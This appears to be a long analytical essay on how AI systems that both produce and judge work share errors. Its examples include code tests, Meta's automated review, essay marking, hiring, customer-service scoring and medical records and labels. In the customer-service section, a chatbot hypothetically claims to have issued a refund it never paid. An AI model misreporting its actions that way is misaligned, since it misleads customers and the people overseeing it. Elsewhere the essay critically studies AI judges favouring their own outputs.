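An AI-written test is in effect a second version of the program, because the model has to work out the right answer from the same specification. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, program versions sometimes failed on the same inputs even though the programmers had worked separately. There is less reason to expect independence when one model writes both the program and the test, and less still if it reads the program before writing the test.

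### Which signals are most independent

A software team can learn about a fault in several ways. The table runs from the least independent signal to the most:

| Signal | How the producing model's mistake can affect it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the same model | The model misreads the specification again | Any shared error |
| Tests that the model generates from the code | The model copies the faulty behaviour into the assertions | Any fault that the assertions treat as correct |
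| Tests from a human specification | The model may misread the specification, unless a person supplies the expected results | Cases that the specification leaves out |
| Execution | The mistake can't hide a crash | Wrong answers that cause no crash |
| Reverts (undoing a merged change) | A similar model may decide what to revert | Faults that nobody notices |
| Production incidents | A similar model may write the report or assign the cause | Faults that cause little or late harm |

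The order is approximate. A crash is about as objective as evidence gets, but running a program shows only what it did, and judging whether that was right requires one of the other signals. Reverts and incidents are placed where they are because they come after real users have used the program. They would be less independent, and belong higher in the table, if a company let the coding model watch the logs, decide which faults deserve a response and write the reports.

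The more independent signals also arrive later and cover fewer faults. The customer whom `can_return` refuses on day 30 may keep the kettle without complaining, so the company could run the faulty function for years without an incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) lists further gaps in Meta's data. Engineers may fix a fault before it becomes an incident, they revert some changes only as a precaution, and they can't always tell which change was responsible when several arrive close together.

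Few companies seem to collect this evidence. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 30% said theirs track how much AI text processing they pay for. Another 24% said theirs track no code review metrics.

### Production incidents at Meta

Meta tracks reverts and incidents, and its figures look like strong evidence for automated review. Adams and colleagues describe RADAR, a system that reviews changes by people and AI tools and can merge some without a human reviewer. RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Its changes had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

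Meta sends RADAR the changes least likely to cause an incident, so the second ratio is less remarkable than it would be for a random share of Meta's code. A separate machine-learning model scores every change for risk, mainly the risk of a production incident. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. For AI-written changes, the limit is usually the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for sources with a good record.

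RADAR also selects changes by past outcomes. Its main AI coding tool works from runbooks (standard instructions for one type of change), and a runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. The language model that reads the code then rejects any change that shows signs of risk. The changes it classifies as safe include reformatting, editing comments and removing unused code, which would seldom cause an incident whoever reviewed them.

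An example in the paper illustrates how much selection alone can lower the incident rate. If the risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes, it catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then have 6 times the average incident rate, while the other 90%, which cause the remaining 40%, have 0.44 times the average. That is a 13.5-fold difference before anyone reviews the changes. RADAR's rules exclude far more than the riskiest 10%, so selection could explain much, possibly all, of the fiftyfold difference.

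The smaller difference in reverts fits this explanation. The risk score mainly predicts incidents, so selecting by it should reduce incidents more than reverts. Better review would probably have reduced both by more similar amounts, although precautionary reverts may make the comparison less clear. According to a footnote, experts examined every incident, and they seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That would be some reassurance about the faults that got through, but it is a judgement made in hindsight.

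Adams and colleagues also say that safety held up after Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. As evidence, they cite the same overall ratios, a third and a fiftieth, for all 535,000 changes. Without separate figures from before and after Meta relaxed the limit, a modest rise in incidents could have gone unnoticed.

The researchers say that the comparison isn't causal, because Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. Their figures show that Meta can merge carefully selected changes without human review and have few incidents, but not how many faults the AI reviewer catches or how many errors it shares with the models that wrote the code. To find out, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the incidents in each half, but it would need a great many changes. If one eligible change in 100,000 caused an incident,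 all 331,720 that RADAR merged would have produced about three, too few to tell a good reviewer from a poor one.

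## Grading and performance evaluation

In education and much office work, no later event shows whether a grade was right, so the grade is often the only outcome anyone records. A customer may eventually run into a fault in a program and report it, but nothing similar exposes an essay that deserved 52 marks and got 66.

Suppose a university gives its students an AI writing tutor. The tutor comments on drafts, the students revise them, and an AI marker grades the revisions. Marks rise, and the university renews the tutor's contract. If the tutor and the marker share a mistaken idea of what makes an essay good, students will have learned to write essays that fit that idea, and their higher marks will look like evidence that the tutoring worked.

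### How AI marks differ from human marks

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays that academics had already marked. They tried each model in four setups, two of which included examples of human marks. The academics' average was 66.1 out of 100. Seven of the eight AI averages were higher, by up to 7.3 marks, and the other was 3.6 marks lower.

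The AI's marks for individual essays differed far more, from 24 below the human mark to 21 above. (The 40-mark gap that Times Higher Education reported was for organisation, one of the seven criteria.) The AI tended to give weak essays too many marks and strong ones too few. According to the researchers' statistical model, it would give about 66 to an essay that an academic gave 50, and about 67 to one that an academic gave 80.

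Some of this shift towards the middle would happen with a second human marker too. Each essay had only one academic's mark, and the researchers chose essays to cover a wide range of marks. An essay that got 50 from an unusually strict academic would get more from almost anyone else. But a second academic probably wouldn't have moved the marks so far. Having the same model mark each essay several times wouldn't help much, because its overall marks typically varied by only one or two points.

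If tutoring improved an essay from 50 to 60 by human standards, markers like these would hardly change its mark, though they may respond to changes in length or wording. A team led by the University of Cambridge (2026) tested three leading systems, including the April 2026 versions of Claude and ChatGPT, on more than 750 psychology essays. The systems chose the same broad grade band as human examiners 35% to 65% of the time. They too undervalued the best essays and overvalued the worst, and according to the university's *AI in university assessment*, their marks depended too much on length and range of vocabulary. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models marked essays down for informal or non-native wording, but gave most maths answers nearly full marks regardless of phrasing.

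An AI tutor can easily improve an essay's length, vocabulary and phrasing without improving its argument. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing* (Sparks, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which four older models commented on 600 school essays. The models concentrated more on spelling and grammar when the prompt described a student as unmotivated, and more often suggested improvements to the argument when it described the student as motivated. A student described as unmotivated who followed the advice might well get a better mark from an AI marker for a cleaner version of the same weak argument. The researchers tested only the feedback, so this effect on marks is an inference.

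Francis and Shore ran a small early test, reported in *Does GenAI Write Good Science, and Does It Know Whether It Can?*, in which three models wrote 45 bioscience essays in full. AI markers gave the essays 68% on average, while final-year students who had practised with the marking scheme gave them 41% to 46%, depending on the model. The AI markers also missed faults in the references, some of which were invented. The high marks could reflect favouritism towards AI writing, but Kay and colleagues' results suggest that AI markers give almost any essay a mark in the high sixties. Either way, a university that relied on the AI marks would not have learned how poor the essays were.

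Marks compressed into a narrow range are harder to correct than generous ones, because a university can't recover differences between essays that the marker never recorded. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent marked 20 handwritten exam papers an average of 0.68 marks higher than a human grader did, even with detailed rubrics. A university could adjust for that generosity by subtracting 0.68 marks from every paper.

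### AI-written feedback and answers, judged by AI

The university could have an AI model rate the tutor's comments instead of looking at students' marks. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, using 90 answers from a programming course in which students explained in plain English what a piece of code does. OpenAI's o1 model wrote feedback on every answer, and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on 30 each. Three of the researchers scored all 360 messages out of ten without knowing who had written them, and then o1 scored the same messages.

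The human raters gave o1's feedback an average of 8.5, higher than seven of the nine assistants, whose averages had a mean of 7.9. But o1 scored its own feedback higher than the human raters did and the assistants' feedback lower, so it exaggerated a real advantage.

The model overrated its own feedback on multiple criteria, including whether the message identified the student's mistake. That could be a shared error rather than self-preference, and the study had no second AI judge to help distinguish the two.

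*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI raters with a panel of ten physicians. Both groups judged whether five models had correctly filled in the missing term in each of 3,800 German medical exam questions. The best AI rater, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority view almost as well as an individual physician did (0.69 against 0.71 on a scale that adjusts for chance agreement).

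To test for bias, the researchers compared how often a model accepted its own answers with how often raters from other model families accepted the same answers. Four of the five models accepted their own answers more often, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B accepted its own 4 points less often. The researchers also tested six pairings of a rater with another model in its family. In five of them, including Gemini 3 Flash rating an older Gemini model, the rater accepted answers 4 to 12 points more often than raters from other families did. A rater can therefore agree closely with physicians overall and still be more likely to accept answers from related models.

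Like the earlier study of US doctors' questions, this test uses other AI models as the standard of comparison, so it can't show that the generosity was wrong. Unlike that study's rankings, it also doesn't subtract a rater's general leniency, so a model that accepted everyone's answers 10 points too often would appear to favour itself. Physicians judged 98% of the answers, so a further analysis using their verdicts could settle both points.

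The raters could also decline to judge an answer. The typical physician declined for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine AI raters declined at most 0.51% of the time overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A grading system that used one of these seven and sent only the declined answers to a person would send almost none.

### Who scored the essays in the Michigan trial

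*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Michigan trial that came close to having AI grade work revised with AI feedback. The trial took place in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For the first essay, a randomly chosen group of assistants wrote feedback with suggestions from FeedbackWriter, a tool based on GPT-4o, and the others wrote theirs without it. The groups swapped for the second essay. FeedbackWriter judged whether the draft satisfied each item in a detailed rubric and proposed a comment that the assistant could use, edit or ignore.

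Revisions by students who got the AI-assisted feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher, or half a standard deviation. But GPT-4o did the scoring, using the same rubric-based procedure that had produced the suggestions. The researchers preferred its scores to the assistants' marks, which varied widely between assistants. They also argue that self-preference is a limited concern, because students wrote the essays and the AI could influence the writing only indirectly.

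That argument doesn't account for shared errors. One rubric item requires students to explain that consumers and producers both bear the burden of a tax. Suppose a draft explains this in unusual words and GPT-4o misses it. The assistant passes on the suggested comment, the student adds a plainer sentence, and GPT-4o then counts the item as satisfied. The score rises although the student understood the point all along. An assistant working without AI might notice a real gap that GPT-4o overlooks, but the student's score won't rise when they fill it.

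An expert marked 60 of the essays by hand and agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgments. With 35 rubric items per essay, that is about five wrong judgments in each, while the gain from AI-assisted feedback was about two items. The errors would largely cancel out if they affected both groups equally, but the 84.6% figure combines the groups, so it can't be used to check this. The expert spent about 13 minutes on each essay. At that speed, a person could have scored 64 revisions from each group in about 28 hours, and a sample of that size would usually be enough to detect an effect this large.

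The trial also included a more independent measure, a short test on the same economics that students could take after each essay. People marked the tests by hand without knowing which feedback a student had received. The researchers found no difference between the groups, but their analysis held the quality of the revised essay constant, which could hide any learning that came from revising better. The unadjusted averages were 59% with AI-assisted feedback and 56% without. However, the second test was much harder and made up a larger share of the results for students without AI-assisted feedback, which is enough to explain the three-point gap.

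The researchers suggest that one revision gives students too little practice on each concept to affect their test results. That may be right, but the trial provides no evidence that students learned more. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* nevertheless presents the trial as evidence that AI can improve learning outcomes, and mentions neither the test nor the AI scoring.

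### Why 88% agreement is weak confirmation

The assistants left 88.7% of GPT-4o's rubric judgments unchanged. The university describes this as agreement, and Lu, Ju and colleagues cite it to support using GPT-4o to score the essays. But the assistants could see each judgment as they marked, and any judgment they didn't reverse counted as agreement, whether or not they had checked it.

The 88.7% figure could come from different levels of accuracy. If the assistants checked every judgment and disagreed with 11.3%, 88.7% would remain undisputed. The same share would remain undisputed if they checked a random half and disagreed with 22.6% of those, even though GPT-4o would have been wrong twice as often.

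Seeing a suggestion can also change the judgment of someone who checks it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. FeedbackWriter highlighted sentences as relevant, so it influenced where the assistants looked and what they expected to find. They found it easier to correct the AI when it was too strict than when it was too lenient. One assistant preferred a strict AI because, if it wrongly approved something, "I might skip over something".

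The assistants do seem to have checked the tool's work. They said in interviews that they formed their own view first, they spent about as long marking with the tool as without it, and they reversed more than 2,700 judgments. Their disagreement rate of 11.3% was also not far below the expert's 15.4%. However, corrections fell from about 4.5 per essay on the first assignment to 0.7 on the second. The researchers attribute this to a clearer rubric, but less careful checking would produce the same drop. Different assistants used the tool the second time, so the drop can't simply be the result of people growing complacent with it.

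A better comparison would have been between GPT-4o's scores and the marks given by the assistants who worked without FeedbackWriter. GPT-4o scored the same essays, and these assistants saw no AI judgments, so the suggestions could not have affected their agreement.

### Hiring and appraisal

Employers had a version of this problem long before AI. They judge a hiring test by comparing its scores with a later measure of success at work, which personnel psychologists call the criterion. In *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) described how a criterion becomes contaminated when it includes something other than performance. For example, a supervisor who knows the test scores may rate high scorers more favourably. The test then seems to predict success at work better than it does, because its scores influenced the ratings.

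Even a useless test can look good this way. Suppose test scores S have no relation to actual performance P, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the supervisor's rating is P + 0.5S. The correlation between test and rating is then

0.5 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.45

An employer who took this at face value would probably rely on the test even more.

The usual remedy is to hide the scores from the supervisor. This may not work if the same model makes both judgments, because its preferences affect the appraisal even if it never sees the score. Suppose the appliance maker uses one model to shortlist applicants for its customer service team and later to write appraisals of those it hires, based on their emails and self-assessments. If the model favours a polished style in a CV, it will probably favour the same style in a self-assessment.

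AI models seem to favour AI-written applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common and had seven models write their own versions. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the original, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a CV, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

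Buying the appraisal model from another developer might not solve the problem. DeepSeek-V3 preferred CVs it had written to those written by two other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not consistently prefer theirs to other models' versions. Much of the bias against human-written CVs may therefore be a preference for AI prose in general. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also reports preferences that don't depend on the candidate's quality, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies make similar errors when they rate CVs. People may also reward polish, as Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which algorithmic help with writing CVs increased hiring.

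There is little evidence on appraisals. Xu and colleagues' simulations end at the shortlist, so they can't show whether an AI appraiser overrates people whom a similar model selected. That suspicion is reasonable given how AI judges treat CVs and essays, but an employer would have to test it.

Contamination can also come from how work is assigned. If a model gives the easy complaints to the employees it rates highly, they will resolve more cases, and even an accurate count of resolved cases will seem to confirm its ratings. Personnel psychologists call this opportunity bias. Assigning some cases at random would give the employer a fair comparison, but replacing the AI appraiser with a human manager wouldn't remove the bias.

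### AI scores for AI customer service

In customer service, one model may answer the customer while another scores the conversation. Suppose an appliance maker's chatbot misreads "within 30 days" in the returns policy as excluding day 30, and tells a customer that she can't return a kettle that day. The scoring model checks the transcript against the policy, makes the same mistake, and gives the chatbot full marks for accuracy. It also counts the problem as solved because the customer replied "OK, thanks".

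The transcript can also contain false information, for example if the chatbot claims to have issued a refund that the company never paid. Research on AI judges and agents in other settings suggests these risks, but there is little direct evidence of how often they affect customer service scores.

### Outcomes that depend less on the model

Schools and employers can look for results that arise without an AI grade, though each misses something:

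| Outcome | Why it depends less on the model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A later exam without AI, marked by people | The student works alone and no model judges the answers | Skills that the exam doesn't test, such as revising a long essay |
| Staff retention | Payroll records show who stayed | How well people worked, and why others left |
| Repeat complaints | The customer decides whether to come back | Customers who give up, or never learn that the answer was wrong |

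Students can perform worse in exams without AI than their assisted work suggests. Chen, Haldar and colleagues summarise several randomised trials. In one, by Zhou and colleagues, 257 programming students scored higher while they had AI explanations of their errors, but almost all the benefits disappeared on tasks without them. In another, by Pankiewicz and Baker, students who had received AI feedback finished an unaided test faster (27 minutes against 33) but scored no higher.

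Other trials are more compatible with lasting benefits. Meyer and colleagues gave AI feedback to some of 459 secondary school students. It improved their revised essays by 0.19 standard deviations and their next essay, on a new topic, by 0.13. The second gain was not statistically significant, but it was not much smaller than the first, so a lasting benefit remains possible. Kinder and colleagues found that trainee teachers justified their decisions on a new case slightly better after AI feedback than after a standard text by experts, though their decisions were no more accurate. Human raters judged the answers without knowing which feedback the teachers had received.

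An oral exam can test whether students understand an essay that AI helped them write. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) recommends adding one, because a finished essay doesn't show how much its author learned. However, an oral exam takes staff time and may favour confident speakers.

Retention stops being an independent check on AI appraisals once managers act on them. If managers dismiss the people the model rates lowest, those who remain will be the ones it rated highly, and retention will appear to confirm its ratings. Retention data also exclude good applicants whom the model rejected, so an employer would have to hire some rejected applicants to learn how they perform.

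Repeat complaints are useful only if the company can link them to the original complaint. Matching them by order number is safer than letting the chatbot decide whether a complaint is new. A fall in complaints may also mean that customers can't get through to anyone. The company would have to check a sample of refused returns against the delivery dates and the policy to find customers who never complain.

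## Medical follow-up and records written by AI

A missed illness, unlike a badly marked essay, often has consequences that come to light without anyone checking for them. The patient may die, arrive at an emergency department or find a lump, regardless of what an AI model concluded at the last appointment. Other conditions, such as mild depression and early dementia, are often recorded only if someone looks for them, interprets the findings and chooses a code. If the model that missed such a condition also does the follow-up, the condition may never be recorded.

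The line between the two kinds isn't sharp. Nobody overlooks a death in hospital, but a doctor has to interpret its cause, and the hospital that sent a patient home may never be told about a later emergency admission elsewhere.

Suppose a hospital has an AI system phone patients a week after surgery. One patient says the wound is "weeping a bit", the system records this as normal healing, and the hospital counts a recovery. Another doesn't answer because she has been readmitted to a different hospital, and the system records no complaint. The system could reach many more patients than nurses have time to call, and it would find some problems. But unlike the number of readmissions, the number of recoveries would depend on how the system interprets answers and unanswered calls.

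### When a test helps to define the disease

A test's sensitivity is the share of ill patients it finds. To calculate it, researchers need another way to decide who is ill, and incorporation bias arises when the test's own result influences that decision. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe a study in which two cardiologists read patients' charts and decided who had acute heart failure. They could not see the result of the blood test being studied, but they could see the chest X-ray. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which mainly shows that the cardiologists relied on the X-ray. Incorporation bias is the medical counterpart of criterion contamination in staff appraisals.

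The bias can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the test finds 70 of them, and neither the test nor the follow-up ever calls a healthy patient ill. The test's true sensitivity is 70%, but its apparent sensitivity depends on who does the follow-up:

| Follow-up | Ill patients it finds | How many of these the test found | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 70 | 70% |
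| A similar model, which finds the same 70 plus 5 more | 75 | 70 | 93% |
| A nurse whose misses are unrelated to the test's | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Only patients whom the test flagged | 70 | 70 | 100% |

The nurse finds fewer ill patients than the similar model but gives the right estimate. She also finds 18 of the 30 cases the test missed, while the model finds 5. However, she wrongly counts 28 of the test's correct findings as false alarms.

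Kohn and colleagues would reserve the term "incorporation bias" for a follow-up that takes the test's result into account. If the similar model doing the follow-up reads each case afresh and misses the same patients as the test, they would call it an imperfect standard with correlated errors. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but hiding the test's result from the follow-up model would fix only incorporation bias.

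A study of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough, provides a real example of correlated errors. A genetic test detected 10 of the 27 cases and a bacterial culture detected 8, with 5 detected by both. Measured against the culture, the genetic test's sensitivity appears to be 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, but it was really 10 out of 27, or 37%. Even 37% may be too high, because the study assumed that anyone with a positive genetic test had whooping cough.

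The last row of the table also has a real example. One study of 1,366 children found that pain in the lower right abdomen was 96% sensitive for appendicitis, but it included only children who had had their appendix removed. Children with appendicitis but without that pain would rarely have had surgery, so the study would have included few of them.

### Cancers that surface between screenings

A breast screening trial in Sweden comes much closer to measuring an independent outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

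The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. Typically a woman notices a lump or some other change and sees a doctor, and a laboratory examines a tissue sample. The AI reader is not involved in this diagnosis. If it and every similar system would overlook a certain kind of tumour, the tumour still grows until someone notices it. The outcome would be less independent of the AI if clinics used the same system to decide which lumps need a biopsy.

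Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, which it narrowly did. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and AI did not lead to more false alarms.

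The detection rate is a less independent measure of the AI's benefit than the number of interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised the detection rate to about 78%. As the two groups should have started with similar numbers of tumours, many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment, and these figures can't show which.

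Collecting independent evidence took years and required many women. The trial enrolled its first participant in April 2021, and its interval cancer results came out in January 2026. By then, a hospital might well have replaced its AI software. The main comparison was based on about 175 interval cancers among 106,000 women. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a real 12% reduction in interval cancers.

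### From the consultation to the code

Most medical AI gets a much weaker check, against whatever is in the patient's record. AI increasingly writes that record too. An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, and Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, cite one large medical group that generated more than 2.5 million notes this way within a year. A mistake can then pass through the following steps:

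1. The scribe drafts a note, and the doctor signs it, with or without changes.
2. Coding software reads the note and assigns diagnosis codes, often for billing.
3. A hospital or developer collects the codes and treats them as the patients' true diagnoses.
4. It uses them as labels, either to measure how accurate a model is or to train the next version.

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends, and the AI scribe records only the poor sleep. The coding software then assigns a code for insomnia but none for depression. If the hospital tests a screening model against this record and the model also missed her depression, the test counts the miss as a correct answer. When the scribe and the screening model are similar, the record is contaminated as a check on the model, even though each step worked as intended.

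Omissions like this one are common in tests of AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports how 20 systems that the province later approved handled the same two simulated consultations. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one consultation, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 9 made things up, such as a statement that there were "no masses found". An invented negative finding makes an error particularly hard to correct, because it would seem to confirm the result of a model that had overlooked a real mass.

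The province still approved the systems, partly because the accuracy of the notes made up only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario made up 30%. Vendors did not have to meet a minimum score for accuracy. The audit also found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked each note.

According to JMIR, physicians objected to the Ontario report. Its test was small, with only two simulated consultations, and it measured drafts that no doctor had corrected. But a larger study by the US Veterans Health Administration also found weaknesses. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for every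 visit, though EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that the difference was not statistically significant for two of the five. According to epocrates, the gap was widest for a patient with back pain and noise in the background, where the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3. Thoroughness was among the AI notes' biggest weaknesses.

*From authoring to editing*, an article on how trainees use AI drafts, points out that the published evidence doesn't show that doctors are good at reviewing these drafts, or that they actually review them. Studies have mostly measured time saved and workload. Doctors might still catch most of these mistakes before signing.

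Togunwa and Platt cite research in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers. If an AI scribe has the same disparity, its omissions will be concentrated in Black patients' records, and a model that performs badly for those patients could look better than it is.

It is unclear how far scribes' errors have already spread into labels. Togunwa and Platt's argument is conceptual, and they say that few studies have examined how AI-written notes affect later analyses or predictive models. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a second model repeated an unsupported diagnosis from the notes.

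### Sepsis labels that depend on doctors' orders

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and no single test determines whether a patient has it. Researchers therefore often apply the Sepsis-3 definition to hospital records, which requires both signs of failing organs and a suspected infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted an infection as suspected if a clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics at around that time. A patient whose infection nobody suspects therefore does not count as having sepsis.

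A model can score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of a widely used model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.62 when they included all predictions made before the patient met the definition of sepsis, but 0.47 when they excluded those made after doctors had recognised it. According to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model seemed to be responding to tests and treatments that doctors had already ordered.

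The second version does much better on this check. Wong and colleagues tested it during 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The range fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

That check removes predictions that came too late, but the label still depends on doctors' orders, and the model was sending alerts during the study. An alert might lead a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics for a patient with mild organ problems who would have recovered without them. The patient would then meet the definition of sepsis, and the model's prediction would appear correct.

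Wong and colleagues' data limit how common this could be, but don't rule it out. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the visits the model flagged never met the definition, so a high score doesn't create the label by itself. The rate of sepsis also stayed close to its historical level after the hospitals introduced the new model. However, the old model had already been sending alerts, so the historical rate may have included cases that alerts had helped to create.

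The comparison between the two versions has a similar weakness. The new model outperformed the old one at every hospital, but the old one ran silently, so only the new model's alerts could influence the labels. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that the estimated difference in accuracy between two tests was strongly biased only when one test shared the reference standard's errors and the other did not. The new model is probably still better, since the old one's AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.84, but the true improvement may be smaller than the measured one.

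Orders for antibiotics and cultures are also only a rough guide to what doctors believe. Of the ratings in *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* that found neither sepsis nor a general inflammatory reaction, 12.4% were of patients who had received antimicrobial drugs, and 18.3% were of patients whose doctors had ordered blood cultures. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that raised the alarm 3 hours before that point would count as early, although these clinicians would already have been treating the patient for 4 hours.

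### Training on results that the model influenced

A hospital that retrains its sepsis model usually uses its own recent records. Each hospital adjusted the second version of Epic's sepsis model to local historical data before switching it on, and the first version had been sending alerts until then. If the data came from the years when those alerts were running, the new model was trained partly on labels that the old one had influenced.

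A prediction can affect even an outcome as plain as death. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses a model that predicts hospital deaths as an example of a self-fulfilling loop, in which a prediction leads to decisions that make it come true. If doctors limit treatment because the model predicts that a patient will die, the patient may die for that reason, and the next version of the model will be trained on a record that seems to confirm the prediction. A good warning may also lead doctors to save the patient, and the record will then make it look like a false alarm. The records are accurate in both cases, so more careful record-keeping would not solve the problem.

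A model can also prevent the collection of evidence that it is wrong. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers models that flag laboratory tests as unnecessary because their results are easy to predict. If a doctor cancels a flagged test, nobody will know whether the result would have matched the prediction. The researchers simulated this with Stanford hospital records and proposed a statistical method to estimate how the model would have performed on all patients. A hospital could also run a random share of the flagged tests anyway, though this would mean taking some unneeded blood samples.

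The theoretical paper *Clinical Model Autophagy* warns that rare forms of disease may gradually disappear from the data if developers keep training models on AI-written records without tracking which records AI wrote. This is plausible, but the paper reports no measurements from patients. Repeated training on AI output is a problem across AI development, not just in medicine.

### AI raters that avoid extreme scores

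AI models can also produce the outcome directly by scoring a patient's condition. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with a common check for dementia, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. A trained person scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave language models 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score, with a description of all six scores.

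GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, as good as the best model the researchers had trained for the task. But it gave 57 of the 97 unrecognisable drawings a 1 instead of a 0. It gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 accurate drawings, and to 26 of the 100 that deserved a 4.

Any imperfect rater would show some of this, since a mistake about a drawing worth 0 or 5 can only move the score towards the middle. But that is also true of the specially trained model, and 25.6% of its scores were wrong in that direction, compared with 34.0% of GPT-5's. Adding thirty example drawings to the prompt raised GPT-5's share of correct 5s from 22% to 52%, but its share of correct 0s only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical terms from the prompt made GPT-5's scores worse.

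Zhang and colleagues worry most about severely impaired patients, but their screening rule treats any score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so scoring a 0 as a 1 would not change the result. Most of the errors that do change the result are false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, gave 3 or less to 72% of the drawings that should have scored 4 or 5.

Avoiding extreme scores would do more harm in follow-up, where doctors want to know whether a patient is getting worse. GPT-5 gave top marks slightly more often to drawings worth 4 than to drawings worth 5, so a decline from 5 to 4 would hardly show in its scores. AI essay marks have a similarly narrow range. A second opinion from another developer's model might not help, because the Google and Anthropic models in the study avoided extreme scores even more than GPT-5 did.

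### What a fair comparison with human records needs

The best objection to much of the evidence above is that human records are a poor standard too. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. Doctors copy old notes into new ones, mistakes included, and the cardiologists who relied on the X-ray biased a study without any AI. In the Veterans study, clinicians wrote from recordings for an experiment, which may have made their notes better than those of a tired doctor at the end of a shift. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reviews a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes were about as good as those of human scribes for adults, but worse for children.

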